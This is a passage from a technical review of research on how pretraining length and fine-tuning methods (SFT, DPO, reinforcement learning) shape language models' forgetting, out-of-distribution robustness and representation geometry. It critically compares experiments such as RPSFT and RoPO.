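They fine-tuned the checkpoints in three ways. Two were SFT on instruction data, one on the preferred responses from Anthropic-HH and the other on 200,000 examples from the TULU mixture. The third was LLaVA, which teaches a language model to answer questions about images. For each checkpoint, they tried several learning rates and kept the one with the best score on the target task. For the instruction-tuned models, that score came from AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares two models' answers to the same instructions. The out-of-distribution tests were standard benchmarks of reasoning, common sense and reading.

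After SFT on Anthropic-HH, the OLMo-1B model with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it did about as well as a model with 1.5 trillion. With LLaVA, scores on image questions kept improving with longer pretraining, but scores on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell below those of models with less pretraining.

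This is a small effect in one model. Springer and colleagues say it begins at about 2.5 trillion tokens, but only one of their six OLMo-1B checkpoints is past that point. They averaged over three fine-tuning runs, which reduces the noise from fine-tuning but doesn't test whether another pretraining run would have the same dip. They also found no overtraining in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model up to 3 trillion tokens. That model was trained on far fewer tokens per parameter, so the effect might appear later. If the onset depended only on tokens per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it at about 17 trillion tokens.

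Springer and colleagues, however, cite earlier work on translation that did not find that longer pretraining worsened performance after fine-tuning. They also cite a study in which pretraining past convergence improved transfer to new tasks, though they argue that pretraining on web text rarely gets that far.

Another problem with the public checkpoints is that they differ in learning rate as well as in the amount of text, because each model's checkpoints come from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of C4, and ended every run with a learning rate of zero.

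### Adding noise to the weights

Fine-tuning changes the weights in a particular direction, which may differ from one checkpoint to the next. As a simpler test, Springer and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to the weights. They scaled the noise in each layer to the size of that layer's weights at initialisation, so the amount of noise did not depend on how long the model had trained. They measured perplexity on held-out C4 text.

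The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had been pretrained for longer. Springer and colleagues call this progressive sensitivity. Early in pretraining, the base model improved faster than its sensitivity grew, so the noisy model improved too. Later, sensitivity grew faster than the base model improved, and the noisy model's perplexity began to rise. With more noise, this rise began earlier.

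At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning also raised C4 perplexity more the longer the model had pretrained, even though it moved the weights roughly the same distance. The fine-tuning tasks included mathematics text, Python code and sentiment classification.

The curvature of the loss explains only part of this. If the loss is quadratic with Hessian (matrix of second derivatives) $H$, adding noise with variance $s^2$ to every weight raises the expected loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H$. Springer and colleagues found that this kind of approximation worked for small changes to the weights, but when the changes were large, as in fine-tuning, the loss rose much more than the approximation predicted.

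These experiments are good evidence that sensitivity can grow with pretraining even without the learning-rate schedule as a confound. But the models are tiny, and C4 perplexity measures forgetting, not transfer to an unfamiliar task.

### A linear model of growing sensitivity

Springer and colleagues explain the sensitivity with a network of two linear layers, $W_1W_2$, which learns to reproduce a $d \times d$ matrix. The matrix consists of $d$ separate input–output patterns with strengths $\sigma_1 > \dots > \sigma_d$ (its singular values). Starting from very small weights, gradient descent learns the patterns roughly one at a time, strongest first. After it has learned $n$ of them, adding independent noise with variance $\gamma^2$ to every weight gives an expected loss of

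$$\sum_{i>n}\sigma_i^2 \;+\; 2d\gamma^2\sum_{i\le n}\sigma_i \;+\; d^3\gamma^4.$$

The first term is the error from patterns the network hasn't learned. The second arises because the weights of one layer multiply the noise in the other, so the noise adds more error as those weights grow. Learning pattern $n$ changes the total error by $\sigma_n(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)$, which is positive when the pattern is weaker than $2d\gamma^2$.

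The table shows an example with four patterns, of strengths 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and $\gamma^2 = 0.15$, which makes the threshold 1.2. The last column gives the effective rank of the hidden states between the two layers.

| Patterns learned | Loss without noise | Loss with noise | Rise due to noise | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 11.49 | 6.24 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 9.89 | 8.64 | 1.89 |
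| 3 | 0.25 | 10.09 | 9.84 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 10.44 | 10.44 | 3.12 |

The base model improves at every step, but the noisy model performs best after two patterns have been learned. Effective rank rises along with sensitivity but does not cause it. The rise due to noise depends on the sum of the learned strengths, which equals the total variance of the hidden states, however many directions share that variance. A network with a single pattern of strength 7.5 would have an effective rank of 1 and the same rise of 10.44. So in this model, effective rank and total variance would correlate across pretraining checkpoints because they grow together, even though only total variance affects sensitivity.

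Springer and colleagues assume that the fine-tuning task uses the same patterns as pretraining, but with different strengths $\tau_i$. Fine-tuning can change a pattern only if the model learned it during pretraining. The gradient for each layer's weights contains the other layer's weights as a factor, so a pattern with a strength of exactly zero stays at zero. Fine-tuning changes the strength of each learned pattern from $\sigma_i$ to $\tau_i$, which adds $(\tau_i-\sigma_i)^2$ to the pretraining loss. Fine-tuning can therefore do more damage to a model that has learned more patterns.

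This growing damage does not always make longer pretraining harmful. If pretraining had stopped before pattern $n$, the error on that pattern would have been $\sigma_n^2$. Learning it first therefore changes the final pretraining loss by

$$(\tau_n-\sigma_n)^2-\sigma_n^2=\tau_n(\tau_n-2\sigma_n),$$

which is positive only if the new task needs the pattern at more than twice its original strength. If fine-tuning erased the pattern completely, the model would merely return to the loss it would have had without learning it. Springer and colleagues call overtraining "inevitable" without regularisation, but their theorem includes a condition of this kind: the fine-tuning task must require the later patterns to be much stronger than pretraining made them. In the linear model, ordinary forgetting is not enough.

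### When regularisation helps

Regularisation here means adding a penalty $\lambda$ times the squared distance between the fine-tuned network's matrix and the pretrained one. Each learned pattern then ends at a weighted average,

$$\frac{\tau_i+\lambda\sigma_i}{1+\lambda},$$

and learning pattern $n$ is harmful only if $\tau_n > (2+\lambda)\sigma_n$. A stronger penalty therefore delays the point at which more pretraining starts to hurt, but it also leaves the model further from what the new task requires. For a pattern with $\sigma = 1$ and $\tau = 4$, the trade-off is as follows.

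| Penalty $\lambda$ | Final strength | Error on pretraining task | Error on fine-tuning task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.56 | 5.06 |

A model that had never learned this pattern would have errors of 1 and 16. With $\lambda = 2$, the model with longer pretraining matches it on the pretraining task and does much better on the new one. The cost of regularisation is thus a cost relative to unrestricted fine-tuning of the same model, and stopping pretraining early could be worse still. (One penalty applies to every pattern, so it also holds back patterns that needed no protection.)

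In their language models, Springer and colleagues limited the size of the update through the learning rate instead of an explicit penalty. A lower rate reduced the damage to C4 perplexity but often gave worse results on the fine-tuning task. Even with the best rate for each task, C4 perplexity eventually worsened with longer pretraining after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks shown for the 30-million-parameter model, and perplexity on the task itself eventually worsened for two.

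Whether tuning the learning rate prevents overtraining depends on how the best rate changes with pretraining. If it falls quickly, the smaller updates can offset the model's growing sensitivity, and performance improves on both the old and the new data. If it falls slowly, the model may keep improving on the new task while getting worse on the old data. If it stays constant, performance on both can eventually get worse. Springer and colleagues suggest other remedies that they did not test, including replay of earlier data and the two-stage method of Kumar and colleagues, which trains the output layer first.

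### The experiment on OLMo-2-1B

Li and colleagues fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on about 161,000 conversations from Anthropic-HH, again using only the preferred responses. They made two passes through the data with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and repeated the SFT runs with five random seeds. They measured the loss on held-out Anthropic-HH conversations (in distribution) and on AlpacaFarm (out of distribution).

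With longer pretraining, the in-distribution loss after SFT fell steadily, while the out-of-distribution loss levelled off or got slightly worse, according to the caption of a more detailed figure in the paper's appendix. The main text says only that the out-of-distribution loss increases, and the caption of the accompanying figure says only that generalisation "saturates".

The gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution loss can widen even when the out-of-distribution loss plateaus. If the in-distribution loss falls from 1.5 to 1.4 while the out-of-distribution loss stays at 1.8, the gap grows from 0.3 to 0.4, although the model has not become worse on either kind of data. Li and colleagues describe these losses only after SFT, so we cannot tell how much fine-tuning improved or worsened each checkpoint on AlpacaFarm.

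For a second test, they fine-tuned another copy of each checkpoint on AlpacaFarm. Both versions answered the AlpacaEval instructions, and Cohere's Command A judged which answer was better, with a correction for length. The win rate of the Anthropic-HH version fell from 14 to 9 per cent as pretraining grew longer. Li and colleagues conclude that models with longer pretraining are more sensitive to a change of distribution under SFT.

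The win rate depends on both models, however. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a fall from 14 to 9 per cent means the difference between their quality scores grew by 0.5. The Anthropic-HH version could have become worse by 0.5, the AlpacaFarm version could have improved by 0.5, or both could have improved, by 1 and 1.5 respectively. Li and colleagues expected the AlpacaFarm version to win because its training data resemble the test, so its growing lead may simply mean that it learned its own task better.

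The same appendix figure also compares the Anthropic-HH version of each checkpoint with the Anthropic-HH version of the final one. Models from late in pretraining won almost 50 per cent of the time, so the last part of pretraining made little difference to their quality on AlpacaEval. This is evidence against the Anthropic-HH models getting much worse, and it makes improvement in the AlpacaFarm versions a more plausible reason for the falling win rate.

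It also differs from the drop that Springer and colleagues found on AlpacaEval after the same kind of SFT on the older OLMo-1B. The two teams' summaries are hard to compare because they classify this benchmark differently. Springer and colleagues count AlpacaEval as in-distribution for a model fine-tuned on Anthropic-HH, because it tests instruction following. For Li and colleagues, it is closer to AlpacaFarm, their out-of-distribution set.

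Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each public checkpoint, whereas Li and colleagues used one rate throughout. A fixed rate keeps the updates similar in size, but a different rate might have suited the later checkpoints better. Li and colleagues also took their checkpoints from a single pretraining run with a falling learning rate, so their experiment has the confound that Springer and colleagues removed with their small models. It is also not a fully independent replication, because Springer helped to set up the fine-tuning code.

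### Pretraining length and the rise in effective rank

Li and colleagues interpret the rise in effective rank during SFT as memorisation, and they ran this experiment to support that interpretation. But the experiment varied the length of pretraining, not the size of the rise, and they do not report how much effective rank rose during SFT from each checkpoint. The later checkpoints already had a higher effective rank before SFT began, had been trained on more text and had stopped at a different learning rate. If the results of Springer and colleagues carry over, the later checkpoints were also more sensitive to changes in their weights.

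Even a strong relation between pretraining length and out-of-distribution loss would therefore not show that the rise during SFT causes the loss. Such a relation could mislead, as in the linear example, where effective rank and sensitivity rise together although sensitivity depends only on total variance. The work of Springer and colleagues does not settle whether the rise causes the loss, because they measured weights, losses and benchmark scores rather than the spectrum of hidden states.

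Effective rank both rises and falls during pretraining, which allows a better test of the starting geometry. Researchers could choose two checkpoints with the same effective rank but different amounts of pretraining, and give both the same SFT. If the later checkpoint still lost more, its starting effective rank could not be the reason. To test the effect of the rise in effective rank during SFT, they would have to start every run from the same checkpoint and vary only the size of that rise.

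### No out-of-distribution test of DPO

According to the abstract of Li and colleagues' paper, both SFT and DPO improve performance in distribution and make models less robust out of distribution. The experiment on OLMo-2-1B used only SFT and did not use the rejected responses in Anthropic-HH for training.

For DPO, the paper reports a rise in effective rank in Tülu 3.1 and argues that the DPO loss is contrastive. It does not measure out-of-distribution performance before and after DPO. Its claim about DPO extrapolates from SFT, because effective rank rose in both stages. Springer and colleagues did not use DPO in their experiments and left reinforcement learning for future work, so their results cannot support the claim either.

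The missing experiment would be fairly simple, because Anthropic-HH already contains the preference pairs that DPO needs. Li and colleagues could run DPO from the SFT version of each OLMo-2-1B checkpoint and test each model before and after. Accuracy on tasks with known answers, or win rates against one fixed model, would be easier to interpret than the loss on AlpacaFarm responses, which would be a poor measure because DPO can make good responses less likely even while the model's own answers improve.

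## Interventions that hold the geometry in place

Effective rank and out-of-distribution accuracy may change together during fine-tuning because both depend on something else, such as the length of training. One way to test this is to block a geometric change during training. If the model learns the fine-tuning task as well as it does without the constraint but loses less accuracy on other data, the blocked change was probably part of the cause of the loss. This test only works if the model still learns the task, because a constraint strong enough to prevent learning would also prevent forgetting.

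Minder and colleagues removed the mean shift from finished models. Other researchers have intervened during training, mostly by restricting the model's weights rather than its hidden states.

### Directions in the weights

The singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into separate channels:

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

The vectors $v_i$ are perpendicular input directions and the $u_i$ are perpendicular output directions. The matrix multiplies the input's component along $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $u_i$.

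These directions belong to the weights and do not depend on any text, whereas the directions of variance in hidden states do. If a layer's inputs have covariance $C$, its outputs have covariance

$$WCW^\top = U\Sigma\,(V^\top C V)\,\Sigma U^\top.$$

Rotating only $U$ leaves the effective rank of the outputs unchanged, but rotating $V$ can change it. So preventing rotation in the weights does not necessarily stop the representations from spreading or narrowing.

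### An early peak, then a decline

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, reused the card game of Chu and colleagues, in which the face cards all count as 10 during training but not in the test. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-7B and tested many checkpoints instead of only the last one. In Llama, accuracy under the test rule rose to 17.5 per cent at checkpoint 140 and then declined, while accuracy under the training rule kept improving.

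Much of the early rise came from learning the answer format. At checkpoint 10, 80 per cent of the model's steps had an illegal format and it solved no problems. By checkpoint 50, almost no steps had an illegal format and the model solved 12.4 per cent of problems.

The loss on the new rule was misleading during this period, because it began to rise around checkpoint 50 while accuracy kept improving until checkpoint 140. Jin and colleagues explain that the model increasingly read face cards as 10, which made the target text less likely, but got better at finding an equation when it read them correctly. Li and colleagues relied partly on a similar loss when they tested OLMo-2-1B on AlpacaFarm.

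Jin and colleagues then started reinforcement learning from different SFT checkpoints. In Llama, it recovered some of the lost accuracy only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, and it generally did not exceed the earlier peak. They suggest that reinforcement learning needs both successes and failures to learn from. In Qwen, reinforcement learning from checkpoint 800 raised accuracy under the new rule from 14.1 to 19.7 per cent, but from checkpoint 1,500 it lowered accuracy from 14.1 to 7.7 per cent. The test has 234 problems, so these changes amount to 13 and 15 problems.

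They found a similar decline and partial recovery after SFT on general mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B's average on six other benchmarks fell from 55.3 to 51.1 during SFT and rose to 54.6 after reinforcement learning. The 3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 46.4 to 42.0, then rose to 43.6. Both models scored highest before any SFT, so there was no early peak in this experiment.

These SFT runs used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the same as Huan and colleagues used for RLVR, so SFT can cause this kind of loss without an unusually high learning rate. Reinforcement learning can also do damage. When Jin and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-7B without SFT, the model's safety score fell from 74.5 to 6.5 in 400 steps.

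### Restoring singular values and singular vectors

To find what had changed in the weights, Jin and colleagues combined parts of two SFT checkpoints, one from the peak and one from the end. Replacing the final matrices' singular values with those from the peak, while keeping the final singular vectors, had almost no effect on accuracy under either rule. Restoring the singular vectors from the peak, while keeping the final singular values, changed accuracy much more.

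In Llama, restoring the vectors in the first 10 and last 5 layers recovered some accuracy under the new rule. Restoring them in the first 30 layers caused a large loss under the training rule. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) describes a similar division, in which the middle layers matter most for the trained task and the early and late layers matter more for other data. But in Jin and colleagues' experiments, Qwen's accuracy under the new rule changed little whichever vectors they restored.

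This comparison is weaker evidence about rotation than it seems. The singular values had changed by at most about 0.005, so restoring all the singular vectors nearly restores the earlier checkpoint, which we already know did better under the new rule and worse under the old one.

Almost any small change to a large matrix also shows up mainly as rotation. If $E$ is the change, singular value $i$ changes by about $u_i^\top E v_i$, and the entries $u_i^\top E v_j$ with $i \neq j$ rotate the directions. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, only 4,096 of the 16.8 million entries affect the singular values to a first approximation. Random noise would therefore mostly rotate the directions too. A small example is

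$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the singular values change only from 3 and 1 to 3.02 and 0.98, but the directions turn by 5.7 degrees.

Partial restorations are more informative than full ones, because a full restoration just returns the whole model to an earlier checkpoint. But when a partial restoration replaces only the leading vectors within a matrix, those vectors may not be perpendicular to the ones left in place, so the combined matrix may duplicate some directions and lose others.

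Reinforcement learning did not appear to work by undoing the rotation. Jin and colleagues measured the principal angles between the original directions and those after each stage in one first-layer attention matrix. The angles ranged from about 25 to 90 degrees, and the curves after SFT and after reinforcement learning overlapped. Jin and colleagues say the exact mechanism remains unresolved.

### Protecting the leading directions during SFT

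A more direct test is to prevent some of the rotation from the start. Let $U_k$ and $V_k$ hold the $k$ leading singular vectors of a weight matrix, and let $G$ be its SFT gradient. Jin and colleagues update the matrix with

$$\widetilde G = (I - U_kU_k^\top)\,G\,(I - V_kV_k^\top), \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\widetilde G.$$

The two projections remove any part of the gradient that involves a protected input or output direction. In the two-direction example with $k=1$, only the bottom-right entry, which starts at 1, could change.

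They compared this method with ordinary SFT on the card game.

| Checkpoint | Training rule, ordinary SFT | Training rule, protected | New rule, ordinary SFT | New rule, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8% | 21.8% | 16.2% | 15.4% |
| 400 | 37.6% | 36.2% | 11.5% | 13.7% |
| 800 | 64.0% | 66.7% | 6.0% | 11.5% |
| 1,000 | 66.7% | 70.4% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| 1,100 | 68.4% | 72.7% | 6.9% | 6.4% |
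| 1,200 | 76.1% | 75.7% | 4.7% | 7.7% |

Over the last five checkpoints tested, from 800 to 1,200, accuracy under the new rule averaged 8.5 per cent with protection and 5.7 per cent without it. Accuracy under the training rule averaged 71 per cent with protection and 69 per cent without it, so the protected model did not keep more accuracy under the new rule simply because it had learned less of the training rule. Protection recovered only about a quarter of the fall from 16.2 to 5.7 per cent, or about seven of the 234 problems on average.

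Ordinary SFT turned the leading 256 input directions by only 0.84 degrees, and protection reduced this to zero. Reinforcement learning then turned them by 0.98 degrees, with or without protection. If rotating these directions is harmful, the harm must depend on where they turn as well as how far. The projection may also help because it discards part of every gradient, which probably makes the update smaller.

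### A penalty on part of the weight change

A later paper with the same corresponding author, *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), replaces the projection with a penalty. The method, RPSFT, adds the following term to the SFT loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell} \big\lVert U_{k,\ell}^\top\,(W_\ell - W_\ell^0)\,V_{k,\ell} \big\rVert_F^2.$$

Here $W_\ell^0$ is the pretrained matrix in position $\ell$, and $U_{k,\ell}$ and $V_{k,\ell}$ are its leading singular vectors. The main experiments use $k = 768$ and $\lambda = 1$.

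The curvature of the loss motivates the choice of these directions. Near a minimum for some old ability, the loss on that ability rises by about $\tfrac12 \Delta w^\top H \Delta w$ when the weights change by $\Delta w$, so changes along high-curvature directions do the most damage. The full matrix $H$ is too large to compute, so the researchers used the squared gradient as a guide and measured how much of it lay between the leading singular directions in the first attention layer. A block with about 5 per cent of the entries held about 20 per cent of the squared gradient. This shows some concentration, but about four-fifths of the squared gradient lay outside the block.

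The name "rotation-preserving" does not quite describe what the penalty does. Written in the pretrained singular directions, the change to a matrix has four blocks:

$$U^\top (W - W^0)\,V = \begin{pmatrix} A & B \\ C & D \end{pmatrix}.$$

The penalty applies only to $A$, which connects the protected input directions to the protected output directions. It doesn't apply to $B$ and $C$, which turn the protected subspace towards the remaining directions. In the two-direction example with $k = 1$, the change that rotates the directions by 5.7 degrees incurs no penalty. Raising the top-left entry from 3 to 3.2 incurs a penalty of $0.04\lambda$, although it rotates nothing. With $k=768$, the penalty restricts rotation among the first 768 directions, but not rotation of the subspace they span towards the other directions.

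*TriCLE* (2026) applies a method of the same name to a vision-language model and reports 90.16 per cent accuracy on ScienceQA, its out-of-distribution test. But the paper's printed formula penalises $B$, $C$ and $D$ and leaves $A$ free, which is the opposite of the original method, so we cannot treat the result as a replication.

### Scores on mathematics and other benchmarks

The RPSFT experiments trained three instruction-tuned models on about 25,000 problems from OpenR1-Math. The in-distribution tests were six mathematics benchmarks. The six out-of-distribution tests covered science, general knowledge, instruction following, safety and truthfulness.

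The researchers compared RPSFT with ordinary SFT and two methods that reweight the training data. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) multiplies each token's gradient by the probability the model already gives that token, which reduces the influence of unfamiliar tokens. Importance-weighted SFT rescales the gradient by a ratio of probabilities. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, maths | Llama 3.1 8B, other | Qwen2.5 7B, maths | Qwen2.5 7B, other | Qwen2.5 3B, maths | Qwen2.5 3B, other |
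|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.6 | 41.6 | 36.5 | 54.1 | 26.7 | 47.3 |
| Ordinary SFT | 25.7 | 43.3 | 37.8 | 52.7 | 25.7 | 41.1 |
| Importance-weighted SFT | 25.8 | 42.2 | 38.5 | 52.1 | 26.6 | 41.6 |
| DFT | 19.7 | 41.2 | 35.8 | 53.7 | 25.9 | 43.8 |
| RPSFT | 26.0 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 53.4 | 26.9 | 42.8 |

RPSFT had the best mathematics average for all three models and did better than ordinary SFT on the other benchmarks. In the smaller Qwen model, it reduced the drop in performance on those benchmarks from 6.2 to 4.6 points. In Llama, ordinary SFT had already improved the average on those benchmarks, and RPSFT added only 0.1 points.

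These figures average four answers to each out-of-distribution question. With one answer per question, RPSFT's advantage over ordinary SFT in Llama was 3.6 points instead of 0.1. This discrepancy suggests that small gains are unreliable. MMLU-Pro, one of the six benchmarks, seems to have been run on only 70 questions, since its one-answer scores are all multiples of 1/70.

The advantage persisted after further training with reinforcement learning. Models that started from RPSFT scored 0.4 to 2.3 points higher in mathematics and 1.1 to 1.4 points higher on the other benchmarks than those that started from ordinary SFT.

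### The effect on hidden states

The researchers also measured how far each model's average hidden state moved from the original model's on each benchmark, and RPSFT's generally moved among the least. They report no measure of spread or rotation in the representations. They measured weight rotation in the leading 512 output directions, all within the 768 that RPSFT protects, so some reduction in rotation there follows from the penalty itself.

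A smaller mean shift did not always go with better performance. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, DFT often moved the average hidden state furthest, yet it lost only 3.5 points on the other benchmarks, compared with 4.6 for RPSFT. The researchers say DFT lost less because it learned mathematics less well. That explanation fits the 7-billion-parameter model better than the 3-billion-parameter one, because DFT's average mathematics accuracy in the smaller model was slightly higher than that of ordinary SFT.

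### Would a smaller update do as well?

Any penalty on movement tends to keep a model closer to where it started, which could protect old abilities even if the penalised directions have no special role. The theory in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* gives a simple way to see the difference between penalising movement in general and penalising the directions that cause damage. Suppose the weights can move by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ along two directions. Each movement improves the new task by $\delta_i - \tfrac12\delta_i^2$, but only the first causes damage elsewhere, equal to $2\delta_1^2$.

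| Training | Movement along the two directions | Gain on the new task | Damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1, 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Penalty on the sensitive direction | 0.50, 1 | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| Both movements reduced equally | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.875 | 0.84 |

Most of the reduction in damage comes from moving the representations less, though choosing the right direction also helps. Showing that the choice of direction matters requires comparing the two restricted methods at the same gain.

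The closest available control is an L2 penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights, which penalises every direction equally. RPSFT becomes this penalty when $k$ includes all the singular vectors. The researchers also tried ordinary LoRA and several values of $k$. The scores below use one answer per out-of-distribution question.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, maths | Llama 3.1 8B, other | Qwen2.5 7B, maths | Qwen2.5 7B, other |
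|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.6 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 55.3 |
| Ordinary SFT | 25.7 | 41.6 | 37.8 | 51.1 |
| RPSFT, $k=256$ | 26.0 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 52.9 |
| RPSFT, $k=768$ | 26.0 | 45.2 | 39.2 | 53.2 |
| RPSFT, $k=2048$ | 24.0 | 43.0 | 38.4 | 54.6 |
| L2 penalty on all directions | 18.2 | 41.1 | 37.1 | 55.2 |
| LoRA | 18.9 | 41.1 | 35.2 | 48.6 |

The L2 penalty kept almost all of Qwen's performance on other benchmarks but allowed only about half of ordinary SFT's small gain in mathematics. In Llama, it prevented nearly all learning. It used the same strength, $\lambda = 1$, as the narrower penalties, although in a square Llama matrix it covers 28 times as many entries as the penalty with $k = 768$. A weaker L2 penalty might have matched RPSFT's mathematics score with a similar score on the other benchmarks.

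For Qwen, performance on other benchmarks rose steadily as $k$ increased, as we would expect if restricting more of the update simply preserved more of the original model's abilities. The Llama results fit this explanation less well, because RPSFT with $k = 768$ scored higher on other benchmarks than both the original model and the model after ordinary SFT. But a shorter or gentler SFT run might also have done better than both, as checkpoint 140 did in the card game. The Llama advantage also nearly disappeared with four answers per question.

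Training fewer parameters with LoRA does not guarantee better retention. LoRA limits the rank of each weight change but not its size, and the researchers used the same learning rate for it as for full fine-tuning. Llama learned very little mathematics with LoRA. In Qwen, LoRA did more damage than ordinary SFT and did not improve mathematics.

A decisive comparison would adjust the L2 penalty until its mathematics score matched that of RPSFT. A useful control would apply the RPSFT penalty to 768 randomly chosen directions. The comparison should also include lower learning rates. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that lower rates can reduce forgetting but require many more steps, and that mixing in pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting.

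### Constraints during DPO

DPO already constrains training with a reference model, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as an anchor, but this constraint acts on output probabilities and not on hidden states.

The nearest equivalent of the SFT experiments is RoPO, introduced in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025). It treats each column of a weight matrix as a neuron, multiplies all the columns by one trainable orthogonal matrix $R$, and lets each column change in length. Because $R$ rotates every neuron in the same way, the angles between neurons stay fixed.

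Their reason for preserving these angles is a difference they found between SFT and DPO. Hyperspherical energy measures how closely neurons crowd together:

$$\text{HE}(W) = \sum_{i\neq j} \lVert \hat w_i - \hat w_j\rVert^{-1},$$

where $\hat w_i$ is neuron $i$ scaled to unit length. Two neurons at right angles have an energy of 1.41, and two at 60 degrees have an energy of 2. In the query and value matrices of the first two layers, energy fell during SFT and rose during DPO. It rose more when $\beta$ was smaller and the constraint to the reference model was therefore weaker. On this measure the two methods changed the model in opposite directions, although effective rank rose during both in Tülu 3.1. The measurements do not conflict, because one concerns the weights of two early layers and the other concerns final hidden states.

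Models learned the preferences at least as well with RoPO as with ordinary DPO. On Mistral-7B, RoPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 11.4 per cent, compared with 9.7 for DPO and 6.2 for DPO with LoRA. But SamPO, which changes the DPO loss instead of restricting the weights, reached 11.2 per cent. RoPO's answers were also shorter than DPO's, with an average length of 1,042 compared with 1,347. Yang and colleagues also report that RoPO prevents severe forgetting when models are trained on mathematics and tested on commonsense questions.

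RoPO and the SFT methods protect nearly opposite features of the weights. If $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, then $RW = (RU)\Sigma V^\top$, so RoPO can rotate the left singular vectors together by any angle. Jin and colleagues associate this kind of change with worse performance out of distribution. SFT and DPO may cause damage in different ways, or many different restrictions may help because they all limit what training can change. Testing both kinds of restriction with both SFT and DPO, at equal performance on the training task, would help to decide between these explanations.

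### Constraints on the hidden states themselves

RoPO restricts hidden states only indirectly, through the weights that produce them. No published DPO experiment appears to restrict them directly and then compare out-of-distribution accuracy at equal performance on the training task.

During SFT, Liu and colleagues used a diversity penalty, and Minder and colleagues tried blocking the mean shift. Both interventions act directly on hidden states, but neither group gives exact accuracy scores for other tasks. The two-stage method of Kumar and colleagues changes the initial output layer and does not hold the features in place.

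Holding representations in place may also fail to prevent some losses that appear early in fine-tuning. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) examined models fine-tuned on data that left out some previously learned rules. The models quickly stopped generating text with those rules, but could still interpret them in context and use them for prediction. That ability deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning, as the representations gradually drifted. If SFT on ordinary tasks behaves the same way, constraining hidden states would do little against the early losses, because there would be little representational change to prevent.

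## Geometric measures as predictors of benchmark results

A geometric measure can predict a model's performance without causing it. In that case, constraining the geometry would do little to improve it, but a developer could still use the measure to choose between checkpoints. The measure is worth computing only if it adds predictive information to the loss and accuracy figures developers already have.

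Garrido and colleagues first proposed effective rank as a predictor for image networks that learn without labels, and suggested choosing the version with the highest value. Agrawal and colleagues first proposed the decay exponent for the same purpose, and suggested looking for a value near 1. Comparing versions of such a network trained with different settings normally takes a labelled data set. The training loss is a poor substitute, because changing the settings often changes the loss function too. Language models are a harder test for these measures, because the loss on held-out text is easy to compute and already predicts a good deal.

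### SciQ accuracy during pretraining

Li and colleagues tested both measures on SciQ, a set of science questions with four possible answers each. For each of six models, they correlated accuracy with the two measures across pretraining checkpoints.

| Model | Correlation of accuracy with decay exponent | Correlation of accuracy with effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.81 | −0.76 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.67 | −0.71 |
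| Pythia-2.8B | 0.69 | −0.64 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.84 | −0.89 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.84 | −0.84 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.54 | −0.62 |

In every model, accuracy tended to be higher when effective rank was lower. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest effective rank, as Garrido and colleagues proposed for image networks, would usually have been a mistake here.

The sign of the correlation between effective rank and accuracy probably depends on which checkpoints one includes. During pretraining, SciQ accuracy improved both while effective rank grew and later while it shrank. For example, if six successive checkpoints had effective ranks of 100, 200, 300, 250, 200 and 150, and accuracies of 30, 50, 70, 75, 80 and 85 per cent, the correlation would be 0.47 over all six but −1 over the last four.

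Nor do these correlations show that the spectrum adds anything to the loss. Effective rank, loss and accuracy all change as pretraining goes on, so any two of them will tend to be correlated. The partial correlation removes the part that a third quantity $z$ explains:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

For Pythia-1B, effective rank and accuracy have a correlation of −0.76. If the loss had a correlation of 0.85 with effective rank and −0.9 with accuracy, the partial correlation between effective rank and accuracy, controlling for the loss, would be 0.02. Effective rank would then add almost no information about accuracy beyond what the loss provides. Li and colleagues did not report this partial correlation. They calculated their p-values, all below 0.003, as if the checkpoints were independent observations, although neighbouring checkpoints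 from one run are very similar models.

### Keeping or removing the leading directions

Li and colleagues also tested which directions in the hidden state the models need for SciQ. They either removed the part along the leading eigenvectors or kept only that part.

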